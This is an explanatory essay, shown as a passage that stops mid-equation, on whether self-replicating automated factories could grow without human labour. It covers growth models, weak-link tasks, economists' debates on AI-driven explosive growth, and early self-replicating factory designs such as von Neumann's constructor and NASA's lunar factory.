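# Multipliers and exponentiators: whether self-replicating automated production can keep growing without human labour

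## Two kinds of automation: raising output per worker and producing more producers

Automation transfers work from people to machines. Nearly all automation in history has still needed some people, to mind the looms or drive the combine harvester, so the number of workers has limited output. Engineers and economists have also studied a second kind, a system of machines that could produce everything needed to make more of itself, including machines to do the workers' jobs. Nobody has built such a system, but in principle its output could keep growing without human labour. Growth economics, industrial engineering and physics all bear on how fast it could grow and what would stop it.

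Suppose a workshop employs 100 people who each make one chair a day, and the owner raises output per worker by installing machines that let each person make ten. Output rises from 100 chairs a day to 1,000 and is still 1,000 ten years later, because every worker already uses a machine and there is nobody left to hire.

If a factory runs without people and builds one complete copy of itself each year, and every copy starts building immediately, one factory becomes two after a year, four after two years and eight after three. After ten years there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, factories. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a book-length survey of such designs, derives the same series and extends it to about a million machines after twenty cycles. Money that earns 100 percent interest, compounded once a year, grows by the same formula.

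The comparison overstates the factory's advantage in one respect, because after ten years it has produced 1,023 more factories but no chairs. An owner who wanted chairs along the way would have to lower the reinvestment share, which is the part of output that goes into building more productive equipment. The lost growth would compound. If half of every factory's capacity went to chairs, the stock would grow by 50 percent a year instead of doubling, and the decade would end with about 58 factories instead of 1,024.

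The workshop's machines are a **multiplier**, a tool or system that raises output per worker, so output levels off if the number of workers stays the same. The factory is an **exponentiator**, a system that makes everything it needs to build more of itself, so output keeps compounding even if human labour is fixed or absent. Both consist of **capital**, economists' term for produced things used to produce other things, such as machines, buildings, robots and computers.

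**Depreciation** is the share of capital that wears out each year, which the owner has to replace before the stock can grow. For the workshop this is a maintenance bill, but for the factory it also slows growth. If one factory in ten fails each year, the stock multiplies by 1.9 a year instead of 2, and ten years give about 613 factories. According to the essay *Self replication changes*, machines that break down, on average, before they finish copying themselves will dwindle, but once they last several times longer than copying takes, extra durability hardly affects growth.

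The **growth rate**, λ, is a stock's growth per year as a fraction of its current size, compounded continuously. The **doubling time** in years is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693) divided by λ. A factory stock that doubles every year has a growth rate of 0.693 per year, while one that grows at 0.03 per year takes about 23 years to double. Real factories take time to build and start up, which complicates the calculation.

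Compounding is only one of the ways in which a quantity can grow. The table gives four patterns, each starting from 1.

| Year | One-off rise (the workshop) | Linear | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 16 | 120 |
| 10 | 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 39,916,800 |

The linear column shows a factory that builds one new factory a year, where the new factories make only chairs. The last column requires machines that get better at making machines. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the growth theory, uses the letter A for the number of machines a machine can build per year. If A stays constant, the stock of machines grows exponentially. In the last column A rises, so the robots double in the first year and triple in the second.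 The column continues that pattern, which no real system could do for long. The workshop is ahead of the doubling factory for three full years, so early output is a poor guide to which kind of system is producing it.

### The fixed-labour test

A better guide is whether output still compounds when people work a fixed number of hours (possibly zero), techniques stay the same, and output is reinvested in building more capital. While materials and energy last, a system whose output levels off under these conditions is a multiplier, and one whose output keeps growing by a steady percentage is an exponentiator.

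Exponential growth in output is not enough to distinguish the two kinds of automation, because the world economy already grows exponentially with people doing the work. The International Monetary Fund expects growth of 3.1 percent in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), and an economy growing at that rate would double in about 23 years. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, the economist Robin Hanson gives a doubling time of fifteen years for the industrial era.

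In the standard account of economic growth, which Karnofsky sets out for general readers in *The Duplicator*, output depends on labour, capital and productivity, meaning how much a given amount of labour and capital yields. For most of history, more output supported more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output again, so growth sped up. Then richer families began to have fewer children. More output no longer led to more people, and growth settled at a roughly constant rate.

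Without growth in population and ideas, economic growth would depend on capital alone. Capital can't sustain growth at present because factories can't produce the workers needed to run more machines. Hanson estimates that factories can usually double physical capital in somewhere between a few weeks and a few months, but the extra factories would have no staff. As Binder (2026) writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, "you cannot manufacture new workers." People therefore consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the investment that remains goes to replacing worn-out equipment.

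According to Trammell and Korinek, developed countries have improved the technology that makes labour more productive by about 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution. At that rate, the 100 people in the workshop would double their output every 35 years without adding anyone. This growth depends on someone continuing to invent better multipliers, and output would stop rising if the designs stopped improving. An exponentiator needs no new designs because it grows by making more of the same thing. Binder's growth calculation for a fully automated economy assumes no research at all.

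### A loom, a lathe and a sack of seed corn

The power loom is a multiplier because it raises a weaver's output but makes only cloth, not more looms. According to Bessen (2008), in *More Machines or Better Machines?*, an American weaver in 1902 produced over 25 times as much cloth per hour as one in 1802, by tending seven or eight power looms instead of one handloom. Bessen (2015) adds that the number of factory weaving jobs rose during the nineteenth century even though power looms automated 98 percent of the labour needed to make a yard of cloth. Cheaper cloth sold in far larger quantities, and making it took more weavers.

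Looms stopped when a bobbin ran out or a thread broke, and a person had to restart them. Bessen treats this as a queueing problem. If every loom runs for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, one weaver can keep six looms running in turn. A seventh adds no cloth, because the weaver has no time left to tend it. If the stoppages come at random, the gain from each extra loom shrinks gradually instead of vanishing all at once. Under the fixed-labour test, which here holds the number of weavers constant, adding looms soon yields no more cloth. Output was therefore tied to the number of weavers, even though only 2 percent of the labour was left to people.

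The lathe is a harder case because it can help make another lathe, but only with a skilled craftsperson. Machinists have an old saying that it is the one machine tool able to make itself. The lathe that Henry Maudslay built in 1800 could cut another lathe's lead screw, the long thread that moves the cutting tool along at a steady rate, and the teaching notes *The Evolution of Machine Tools* accordingly describe it as "a machine that builds itself". But Hackaday's *The King of Machine Tools* (2018) explains that most of an early lathe came from scraping the necessary flat surfaces by hand.

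Building a lathe takes a machinist and a lathe, but only the lathe gets copied. Suppose 100 machinists have a lathe each, and each machinist can build one more lathe a year. The new lathes sit unused because every machinist is already busy, so the stock grows by 100 a year for as long as the machinists keep working, as in the linear column of the table. A rising number of machines, even machines that help to make machines, doesn't indicate an exponentiator unless the new ones can start work without new people.

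Seed corn copies itself, but its growth still depends on human labour. Farmers once harvested as few as three seeds for each one they planted, according to *Productivity-improving technologies*, a reference article on the history of machinery. Even at that rate, a farmer who replanted the whole harvest each season would turn one sack into 59,049 sacks in ten seasons. But people have to plough, sow and reap, so with a fixed number of farmers the harvest levels off at whatever area they can work. Machinery enlarges that area. Wheat output per hour of labour rose about tenfold in the decades after the Second World War, which is a multiplier applied to a crop that replicates. A weed, unlike wheat, spreads without a farmer until it runs out of ground.

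The last case is AI systems that tell human workers what to build and how. *The Industrial Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, treats this as an early stage of rapid industrial growth, with fully autonomous robot factories coming later. Its figures for the early stage, which are rough guesses, are a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run organisations and another doubling from moving more people into manual work, or about ten times today's physical output altogether. However clever the AI, this growth ends when the workers run out, as in the chair workshop. The paper starts to measure progress in doubling times only when robots take over the physical work.

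### The distinction in economics

"Multiplier" and "exponentiator" are convenient labels, not standard terms. In macroeconomics, "multiplier" usually means something unrelated, the rise in national income that follows a rise in spending. Economists make the same distinction between capital that depends on labour and capital that can reproduce itself, usually by asking which inputs to production can be increased.

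The input that limits growth has changed before. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes land as the scarce input in farming economies before industrialization, when the population grew as the food supply did. With industrialization, machines and factories could be added quickly, so labour became the bottleneck. Its scarcity pushed up wages, and living standards in advanced economies are now about twenty times what they were before industrialization. Multipliers produced that gain by raising output per worker, so they shouldn't be dismissed as the lesser kind of automation.

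Labour is not strictly fixed, because over generations people and their tools produce more people and more tools. Korinek and Donghyun Suh note in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) that economists could treat it as fixed because raising a human being takes so long compared with building a machine. The fixed-labour test deliberately leaves out this slow loop to see whether machines can produce more machines in a faster one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the case where they can as "an industrial base which grows itself". Whether machines can sustain this growth while people still do some of the tasks depends on how well capital can substitute for labour, which the growth equations address.

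Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, use the term "artificial labour" for the input that would let automated production grow without human labour. It does the tasks of a worker, but its owner can accumulate it like a machine. They also distinguish the technical ability of machines to replicate from the ability of the automated sector to finance its own expansion. Building robots takes investment, and during a transition part of that money may still come from the savings of human workers, whose wages the robots may be cutting. Edhan and Hellman use "breakaway" for the point at which saving out of the income from machines and artificial labour funds all of this investment. The fixed-labour test concerns only the technical ability to replicate, so a set of machines could pass it and still stop growing because no one financed more of them.

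## Why the tasks left to humans decide whether growth continues

The fixed-labour test has a compact form in the equation that economists most often use for output:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Y is output per year, K is the stock of capital, L is labour and A is productivity. The exponent α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly output responds to extra capital, and in rich countries it is about one third. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, but doubling capital alone multiplies output by only 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. Doubling output with the same workers would therefore take eight times as much capital.

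With depreciation, these diminishing returns eventually stop growth. Capital grows each year by sY − δK, where s is the share of output reinvested and δ is the depreciation rate. Depreciation rises in proportion to capital, but output rises more slowly, so replacing worn-out capital eventually takes all the investment. If s is 20 percent, δ is 5 percent, and A and L both equal 1, capital levels off at 8 units. Output is then 2, and the 0.4 invested each year only replaces the 0.4 that wears out.

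A better multiplier raises A. Doubling A doubles output at once, and the extra output allows more investment in capital, which raises output further until wear offsets the new investment. In the example, capital climbs from 8 units to 22.6 and output from 2 to 5.7. Trammell and Korinek give the general rule that capital settles at a level proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). With α at one third, doubling A multiplies the plateau by 2^1.5, or about 2.8, but growth still stops there, as it did for the chair workshop.

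**Full automation** is the state in which machines do every task that production needs, including making and repairing machines. Labour drops out and the equation becomes

Y = AK

where A is now the output that a unit of capital yields in a year. Capital grows by sAK − δK, so its growth rate is sA − δ, whether there is one machine or a billion. Nothing in this equation slows growth down as the stock gets larger. In practice materials and energy would.

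Full automation does not guarantee fast growth either. On the first plateau in the example, each unit of capital yielded 0.25 units of output a year. A fully automated economy with that yield, reinvesting the same fifth of its output, would grow at 0.2 × 0.25 − 0.05, which is zero. If it reinvested half, it would grow at 0.075 per year and double in about nine years. If it reinvested everything, it would double in three and a half years.

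### How easily capital replaces labour

Most of the argument among economists concerns what happens between these two extremes, when machines can replace people to some degree. The **elasticity of substitution**, σ, measures how easily. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of capital, firms raise their ratio of capital to labour by σ percent. The standard equation with a constant elasticity is

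Y = [a(AK)^ρ + (1−a)(BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here A is the productivity of capital, B is the productivity of labour, and a is the weight on capital. In the table, a is one half, A, B and L are 1, and capital grows while the workforce stays the same.

| Capital | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 2 | Output, perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 | 50.5 |
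| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 | 5,000.5 |

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative and the capital term shrinks towards zero as capital grows. Output therefore approaches a limit of (1−a)^(1/ρ) × BL, which is 2 in the table. Only more workers or more productive workers can raise that limit.

When σ is above 1, the capital term dominates as capital grows, and each extra unit of capital always adds at least a^(1/ρ) × A to output, which is 0.25 in the σ = 2 column. Capital alone can then sustain growth if the share of output reinvested times this minimum yield exceeds the depreciation rate. With depreciation at 5 percent, the σ = 2 economy would level off unless people reinvested more than 20 percent of output. When σ is exactly 1, the equation at the start of this section applies. Output then has no absolute ceiling, but the return on new capital keeps falling until depreciation stops growth.

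Measured values of σ are mostly below 1. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) relies on a review whose average estimate is 0.3, and mentions more recent estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the United States. Today's economy is a multiplier under all of these estimates.

But the estimates of σ describe existing machines. A firm that could buy a robot able to do any job could substitute capital for labour far more easily, so the robot's arrival would raise σ. Trammell and Korinek therefore treat the question as whether AI makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth alone.

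They also show that robots needn't keep getting cheaper for this to happen. Wages rise as an economy accumulates equipment, and eventually a robot worker at a fixed price becomes a better purchase than another ordinary machine. In their model, with α at one third, firms reach that point when capital per worker exceeds half the robot's price. Erdil and Besiroglu put the American capital stock at $70 trillion and the workforce at 165 million, or about $424,000 per worker. By that rule, American firms would already buy a complete robot worker at any price below roughly $850,000, assuming it wore out no faster than their other equipment. Nobody sells such a robot, so the obstacle for now is what robots can do.

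### When one task in twenty needs a person

Robots are likely to acquire those abilities a few tasks at a time. Suppose every unit of output requires 20 tasks, each taking a twentieth of a worker's day, and doing more of one can't make up for doing less of another. A hundred workers produce 100 units a day. Then someone invents a robot that can do 19 of the tasks as well as a person but can't do the last one at all.

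The first robot frees a person to work wherever labour is short, and output rises to 101 units a day. Each additional robot also adds one unit, just as it would under full automation, until 1,900 robots are working on the 19 tasks and all 100 people are on the twentieth. Output is then 2,000 units a day, and adding another robot doesn't increase it.

A 20-fold rise is about 4.3 doublings, so an economy that doubled every year would grow for a little over four years and then stall. The twentieth task is a **weak link**, a task that holds back total output because doing more of the other tasks cannot make up for it.

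If people had to do one task in 100, output could rise at most 100-fold, or about 6.6 doublings. One task in 1,000 would allow about ten doublings. Halving the share of tasks left to people allows only one more doubling, so an economy could keep growing exponentially only if that share kept halving as fast as output doubled.

Trammell and Korinek describe a related result from Korinek and Suh. If automation always stays ahead of capital accumulation, so that some people are still doing work that machines could do, then an extra machine is always as good as an extra worker. The tasks left to humans slow growth only once there are enough machines to do all the tasks that can be automated.

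The 20-fold ceiling assumes no substitution between tasks. If extra work on the automated tasks can partly compensate for the scarce human work, the ceiling is higher. The next table shows the multiple of the original output at which growth stalls if people do 5 percent of tasks and machines do unlimited amounts of the rest. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti point out that the measured elasticity between capital and labour is an upper bound on σ, since firms can also respond to high wages by automating more tasks.

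| σ between tasks | Freed workers stay idle | Freed workers move to the remaining tasks | Doublings if they move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 4.3 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 72 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 400 | 8.6 |

The column for idle workers uses Jones and Tonetti's formula, (1/f)^(σ/(1−σ)), where f is the share of tasks left to people. The column for workers who move uses Erdil and Besiroglu's, which is equivalent to (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)). Values in the second column are always 1/f times those in the first, which here is 20 times.

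Much of the apparent disagreement about weak links comes from that factor and from the size of f. Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinitely productive automation of all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of American GDP, would raise output by less than a fifth. Their calculation leaves the other two thirds of the economy unautomated and assumes that nobody changes jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that everyone moves to the tasks that remain, and find that output could rise eightfold even if a quarter of all tasks stayed human and σ were only one third. With 5 percent of tasks left, the same σ gives an 89-fold rise. As Erdil and Besiroglu concede, assuming infinite productivity inflates all these results. If AI supplied only nine times the effort that people now put into each task, output could rise at most about tenfold, even if AI could do every task.

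Even a very small weak link can end exponential growth. For example, a factory might be able to copy itself in a year but need a person to press a button to start each copy. If each press takes a minute, 100 people working 2,000 hours a year each can start 12 million copies a year. Starting from one factory, the stock doubles every year for 24 years and reaches about 16.8 million. After that, the factories could make more copies than people can start, so the stock grows by 12 million a year however large it gets. If a tenth of the factories wore out each year, the stock would level off at 120 million.

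The factory with the button is a multiplier by the fixed-labour test, although its output would not have shown this for 24 years. If each copy had needed a full working day of human attention instead of a minute, the doubling would have ended about nine years sooner. Adding people or having them press the button faster only postpones the end, and removing that limit requires a machine to press the button.

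### What past automation suggests

History gives some idea of how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. In a preliminary draft dated March 2026, Jones and Tonetti study the American private business sector from 1950 to 2023, agriculture over nearly the same period, and four industries from 1987 to 2017. In their model, people or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3.

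Official statistics cover output, capital, labour and incomes, but no agency records which tasks machines did in each year. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks essential to each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one in different years. The estimated automated share for private business as a whole was 33 percent in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023.

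In Jones and Tonetti's account, a firm hands a task to a machine at about the time the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving and people mostly don't. They estimate that in private business, machines got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers did at theirs.

They then estimate that at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared if machines had improved just as fast but had never taken on a task they weren't already doing in 1950. (Total factor productivity is the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour don't explain.) The tasks machines weren't doing would have held back growth, even as machines kept getting better at the others.

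The 87 percent estimate of lost growth is sensitive to its assumptions. It falls to 57 percent with σ at 0.1 and rises to 134 percent with σ at 0.5, which means productivity would have fallen. The estimate also relies heavily on ChatGPT's account of industrial history. If automation proceeded at only half the speed ChatGPT reported, the measured advantage of machines over people shrinks to 0.1 points a year, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for lost growth in that case.

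The evidence on computers is more reliable because it comes directly from official accounts. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of business income that goes to computers and related equipment fell from around 4.3 percent in the dot-com years to about 3.0 percent. If computing power could easily have replaced other inputs, businesses would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it became cheaper. We would expect the share to fall, as it did, if σ is below 1.

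For the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model, so that automation helps to produce ideas and ideas make further automation possible. They run it with two speeds of improvement in machines:

- In the version that matches private business since 1950, growth creeps up from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been on the old trend. Whether people must keep a few tasks for ever makes no visible difference for 75 years.
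- In the version where the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth starts at 4.2 percent, approaches 10 percent by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

No real economy reaches infinite income, so the date marks where the model stops being usable. If some tasks are always left to humans, growth in both versions eventually falls towards 0.5 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve at this rate, a figure they chose by introspection.

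Jones and Tonetti's model is consistent with the case for an exponentiator. Once machines do every task in the model, output depends on capital alone, as in Y = AK, and growth takes off. Jones and Tonetti dispute how quickly the economy gets there. Their slow path requires σ to be well below 1 and AI to take over tasks no faster than machines did in business generally or in computer manufacturing.

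The second requirement looks more doubtful now than it would have a few years ago. The industry data end in 2017, before language models could do much programming. Binder reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have now largely stopped writing their own code. Even in the older data, the automation rate in software was rising.

### Nine objections to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu ask whether AI that could do most human work would cause explosive growth, which they define as world output rising at least 30 percent above its previous peak in one year. At that pace the economy would double in under three years. Slow automation is one of nine objections they examine.

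Slow enough automation would prevent explosive growth, even if output eventually reached the same level. A 100-fold rise in output means growth of 58 percent a year if it is spread over ten years, but only 6 percent if it is spread over 80. In reply, they estimate that the longest plausible gap between AI's first noticeable effects on growth and full automation is about 30 to 40 years, and they expect most of the growth to come near the end of it.

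In the fixed-proportions example, if machines take over 1 percent of all tasks every year, starting from none, output takes 50 years to double once. Between year 90 and year 99, the human share falls from 10 percent to 1 percent and output rises tenfold. Slow growth would therefore be consistent with this kind of automation until the last decade of the century.

People may also keep some tasks for two reasons unrelated to what machines can physically do. If AI systems remain unreliable, firms may keep humans to check or approve their decisions. Erdil and Besiroglu allow that this could block explosive growth if it kept a quarter of tasks human and σ were as low as one third. Customers may also prefer people, as audiences do when they pay to watch humans play chess even though computers have long played better. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that this preference would keep a smaller share of tasks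 human, 5 to 10 percent, and they think shoppers substitute between goods fairly readily, so output could still rise more than a thousandfold.

The remaining objections concern regulation, scarce inputs such as land and energy, disappointing research, faulty statistics, the failure of earlier inventions to speed up growth, and the limits of physics. Erdil and Besiroglu judge each of the nine objections unlikely or very unlikely to block explosive growth. They still put the overall odds of explosive growth this century at only about even, assuming AI that can replace workers generally. The nine small risks add up, though by less than if they were independent, because several depend on σ and would become more serious together if σ turned out to be low.

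They also check the cost of replacing human workers with AI. In a model with no technical progress, where investment can produce AI workers as well as ordinary capital, growth exceeds 30 percent a year if an AI worker costs less than s^(10/7) × $150,000, where s is the share of output reinvested. They estimate a cost of $15,000 per worker, excluding the robot body, based on 2023 hardware prices and a mid-range estimate of the computation in a human brain. At that cost, growth above 30 percent requires reinvesting about 20 percent of output. If a brain performs ten times as much computation, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices.

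### Automating research before production

Research is another way around a shortage of workers, since new ideas raise output per worker. The fixed-labour test excludes this effect because it holds techniques constant.

Trammell and Korinek calculate that automating research alone would do less for growth than automating production. They use an estimate that research effort has to grow by about 3 percent a year to raise productivity by 1 percent a year. If machines did the research while people still did the production, higher productivity would raise output, which would pay for more research machines, which would raise productivity again. But each round of gains would be only a third as large as the one before, so the total would come to one and a half times the first gain. With a constant population, growth would still fade away.

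If the ratio is above 1, each round is stronger than the last and growth explodes. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that the ratio is above 1 for AI software and about 5 for semiconductors, assuming chip research has not drawn on progress elsewhere. A temporary surge in research could also matter if it led to machines that could take over production.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model these feedbacks together in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Discoveries in one field make research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. They find that growth becomes faster than exponential when the combined feedback outweighs the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

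According to the column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, AI would need to take over only 13 percent of tasks for growth to become explosive, and 8 percent to double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods.

The 13 percent figure assumes that AI takes over that share of tasks in every sector, including research, and that past returns to research persist. Most importantly, the calculation sets σ between tasks to exactly 1, which rules out weak links. Without new ideas, output would still level off, because automating 13 percent of workers' tasks would raise α only from a third to about 0.42, well below the value of 1 that gives Y = AK.

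Davidson and colleagues accept that real economies have bottlenecks. With σ below 1, each additional batch of AI workers is worth less than the one before, and the growth they cause trails off. They argue that AI could offset this by taking over new tasks quickly enough. In one simulation that leaves out the bottlenecks, fully automating software research and 5 percent of tasks elsewhere produces infinite output within six years. But just above the threshold, the explosion might take many decades.

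Bottlenecks probably slow research more in some fields than in others. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on any area, from cancer treatment to software design, depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. For example, clinical trials can hold up a drug programme but not a programming project.

### Freed workers and heavy industry

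Binder has two replies to the weak-link argument, both about physical production rather than GDP. The first is that if people must still do one task in 20, moving the freed workers to that task lets production grow 20-fold. The second is that Binder expects engineers will probably have automated the last task by then.

The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't refute Jones and Tonetti's projections. Their calculation for cognitive work assumes that workers freed by automation stay idle, whereas their forecasts to 2060 and 2075 already account for workers moving into the remaining tasks. Those forecasts show slow change because in them machines take over tasks slowly. Binder starts with an AI that can do human cognitive work and therefore run robots, which skips most of the transition whose timing Jones and Tonetti are trying to predict.

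Freed workers must also be able to do the remaining work. Trammell and Korinek note that a skill that other people cannot learn acts like a fixed supply of land. Suppose 5 of the 100 workers in the earlier example did the twentieth task, and only 10 of the other 95 can learn it. The task then has 15 workers instead of 100, so output stalls at three times its starting level. Displaced drivers might quickly learn to load machines by hand, but few would learn to repair chip-making equipment.

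Binder's other reply is that an industrial economy can expand without the services that are hardest to automate. Machines need mines, power stations, factories and construction sites, but not lawyers or babysitters. In Trammell and Korinek's model of such an economy, machines make more machines without human help, so capital compounds, but producing consumer goods still requires people. If α is one third in the consumer sector, consumption grows a third as fast as capital. If σ in that sector is below 1, labour limits consumption even as the stock of machines keeps growing.

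Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may stay human for decades fit this division fairly well. They mention helping a dementia patient through a confused night, running a kindergarten classroom, playing professional sport, negotiating a delicate business deal and rewiring a renovated building. The first three are not part of a supply chain for robots, but negotiating deals and wiring buildings are. A new factory designed for robots to assemble might avoid the awkward wiring of an old building.

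Industrial output could therefore grow faster than measured income. As manufactured goods become cheap, human services take up a growing share of spending and hold back GDP growth, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. Income per person could grow slowly, as Jones and Tonetti project, even while the stock of machines multiplies rapidly. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that energy use, chip production and military strength could grow explosively even if human preferences held GDP back.

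Binder's case still requires machines to do every industrial task needed to make more machines, and industry has weak links too, tasks that limit output however productive the others become. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if car makers had automated no new tasks after 1987, they would have lost at least 57 percent of their productivity growth over the next 30 years. A single task in mining, repair or construction that machines could not do would eventually stop the whole system.

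Such tasks would have to disappear far faster than they have in the past. On Jones and Tonetti's figures, the share of business tasks left to people has halved about every 41 years since 1950, and in computer manufacturing about every 16 or 17. Binder estimates that a fully automated industrial economy could double roughly once a year. If an economy growing at that rate began with one task in 20 still needing people, workers freed from the other tasks could meet the need for labour through the first four doublings. After that, with no substitution between tasks, the share needing people would have to halve every year to sustain the growth rate.

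## Designs for a factory that copies itself

Full automation is a single condition in the growth equations, but a real factory that copies itself needs a source for every bolt, chemical, kilowatt-hour and decision that goes into the next one. Mathematicians and engineers have worked on this problem since the 1940s. Each of their designs makes some of these inputs and leaves the rest to nature or to people.

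### Von Neumann's constructor

The mathematician John von Neumann started with the logic of self-replication. Living things reproduce without getting simpler, but in lectures in 1948 and 1949 he described a common intuition that machines can only make things simpler than themselves. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it cuts, and a machine that builds another machine apparently has to contain both a full description of it and the equipment to build it.

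To resolve the conflict, he imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of loose parts. Eight kinds of part might be enough, according to Freitas and Merkle: four that handle signals, plus girders, muscles, welders and cutters. The machine tests each part that drifts against it, keeps the ones it needs and joins them together. It has a constructor that can build any machine from a coded description, a copier that duplicates descriptions, and a controller that switches the other two on in the right order. It also carries a description of all three, stored on a chain of girders where a side girder stands for 1 and a gap for 0.

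The controller starts the copier, which duplicates the description. The controller then starts the constructor, which builds a new constructor, copier and controller from one of the copies. Finally, the controller attaches another copy to the new machine and releases it. The description doesn't have to describe itself, because the machine uses it once as data to copy and once as instructions to follow.

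In von Neumann's version the constructor uses up the description as it works, so growth depends on how many copies of the description the copier makes. If it makes two, the constructor uses one and the offspring gets the other, which leaves the parent unable to reproduce again. Only one machine at a time can reproduce, so the total grows by one each cycle. An editor's note to the lectures adds that if the copier makes three, the parent can keep one. Both machines can then reproduce, so the total doubles each cycle.

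Von Neumann guessed that a machine would need millions of parts before it could build another as complex as itself. He put off the question of energy, and his machine, which nobody has built, could not make its own parts. Burks (1969) explains in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* that the model was meant for studying control and organisation, and that it is too far removed from physics and chemistry to be much use for studying either.

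The choice of starting parts can make self-copying trivial. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) gives the example of a robot that copies itself by inserting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete. Such robots could double in number every few seconds, as long as someone kept supplying the robots that lacked only a fuse.

### From loose parts to raw materials

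In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore proposed an "artificial living plant", a machine that would make its own parts. Freitas and Merkle reprint much of his article. The first model would stand on a seashore and run on sunlight. It would take nitrogen and oxygen from the air, magnesium and chlorine from seawater, and silicon from the beach, with perhaps some aluminium and iron. From these it would make wires, gears, screws, pipes and tanks, and assemble them into another plant. People could harvest the plants for their magnesium, much as they harvest cotton.

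Moore pointed out that an ordinary automatic factory would be simpler to design but would produce at a constant rate. If his plants copied themselves once a year, a figure used only for illustration, one would become more than a billion in 30 years. He gave no starting mass or list of parts, and left engineers to work out how to make each material.

**Closure** is the share of its parts, materials, energy and control that a factory can supply itself. A factory with complete parts closure can make every component it contains, from gears to computer chips. Materials closure means that it gets all the metals and chemicals it needs from its surroundings, including those its processes use up. Energy closure means that it has enough power in the right forms, and control closure means that machines direct the work and deal with faults. Von Neumann's machine had control closure but no parts closure,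 while Moore wanted all four kinds.

A factory also has to make enough of each part, and fast enough. If it needs 1,000 bearings to build a copy and can make only 500 a year, the copy will take at least two years, however quickly the factory makes everything else.

Henry Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit came close to complete parts closure for cars. According to Freitas and Merkle, it took in ore, limestone, coal and rubber, mostly from Ford's own mines and plantations, and turned out finished cars. But a plant that makes every part of a car may still be unable to make another car plant. As an example of a system that can make factories, they cite the engineer George Friedman's observation that American factories as a whole must be able to produce more factories, since new factories come from existing ones.

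Freitas and Merkle call such a system self-replicating even if people control it. It is a multiplier by the fixed-labour test, because the new factories would need new workers. The example shows that closure of parts, materials and energy is possible, but not whether machines can do the work of control.

### NASA's lunar factory

A NASA summer study in 1980 produced a much more detailed design than Moore's. A seed of 100 tonnes, very roughly what four Apollo missions could have carried, would land on the Moon and unfold into a disc 120 metres across. Its inputs would be lunar soil and sunlight. Robots would melt soil into basalt slabs for the floor and dig more soil from a pit around the edge. A chemical plant would use hydrofluoric acid to extract elements from the soil. Other machines would cast and cut parts from basalt, iron, aluminium and magnesium, and robots would assemble them under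 a canopy of solar cells.

The team chose a trial replication time of one year, then checked whether the machinery would fit. Freitas and Gilbreath roughly estimate that the machinery would weigh 63 to 146 tonnes and need 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts of power, with a nominal figure of 1.7 megawatts. Most of the uncertainty in the power comes from the chemical plant. The replication time is a working year, which the team's growth table counts as two calendar years. After 20 calendar years, including two for setting up, there would be 512 factories. If all the finished factories worked together on each new one, there would be 12,367, because capacity would come into use sooner.

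The Space Studies Institute's *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) describes a smaller plant that would weigh 37 tons in total. Its machine shop would take 90 days to make another machine shop, chemical plant and electromagnetic launcher for throwing material off the Moon.

The NASA team also calculated how much soil the factory would have to process. For each element, the soil needed per kilogram of factory is

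R = O / (E × I)

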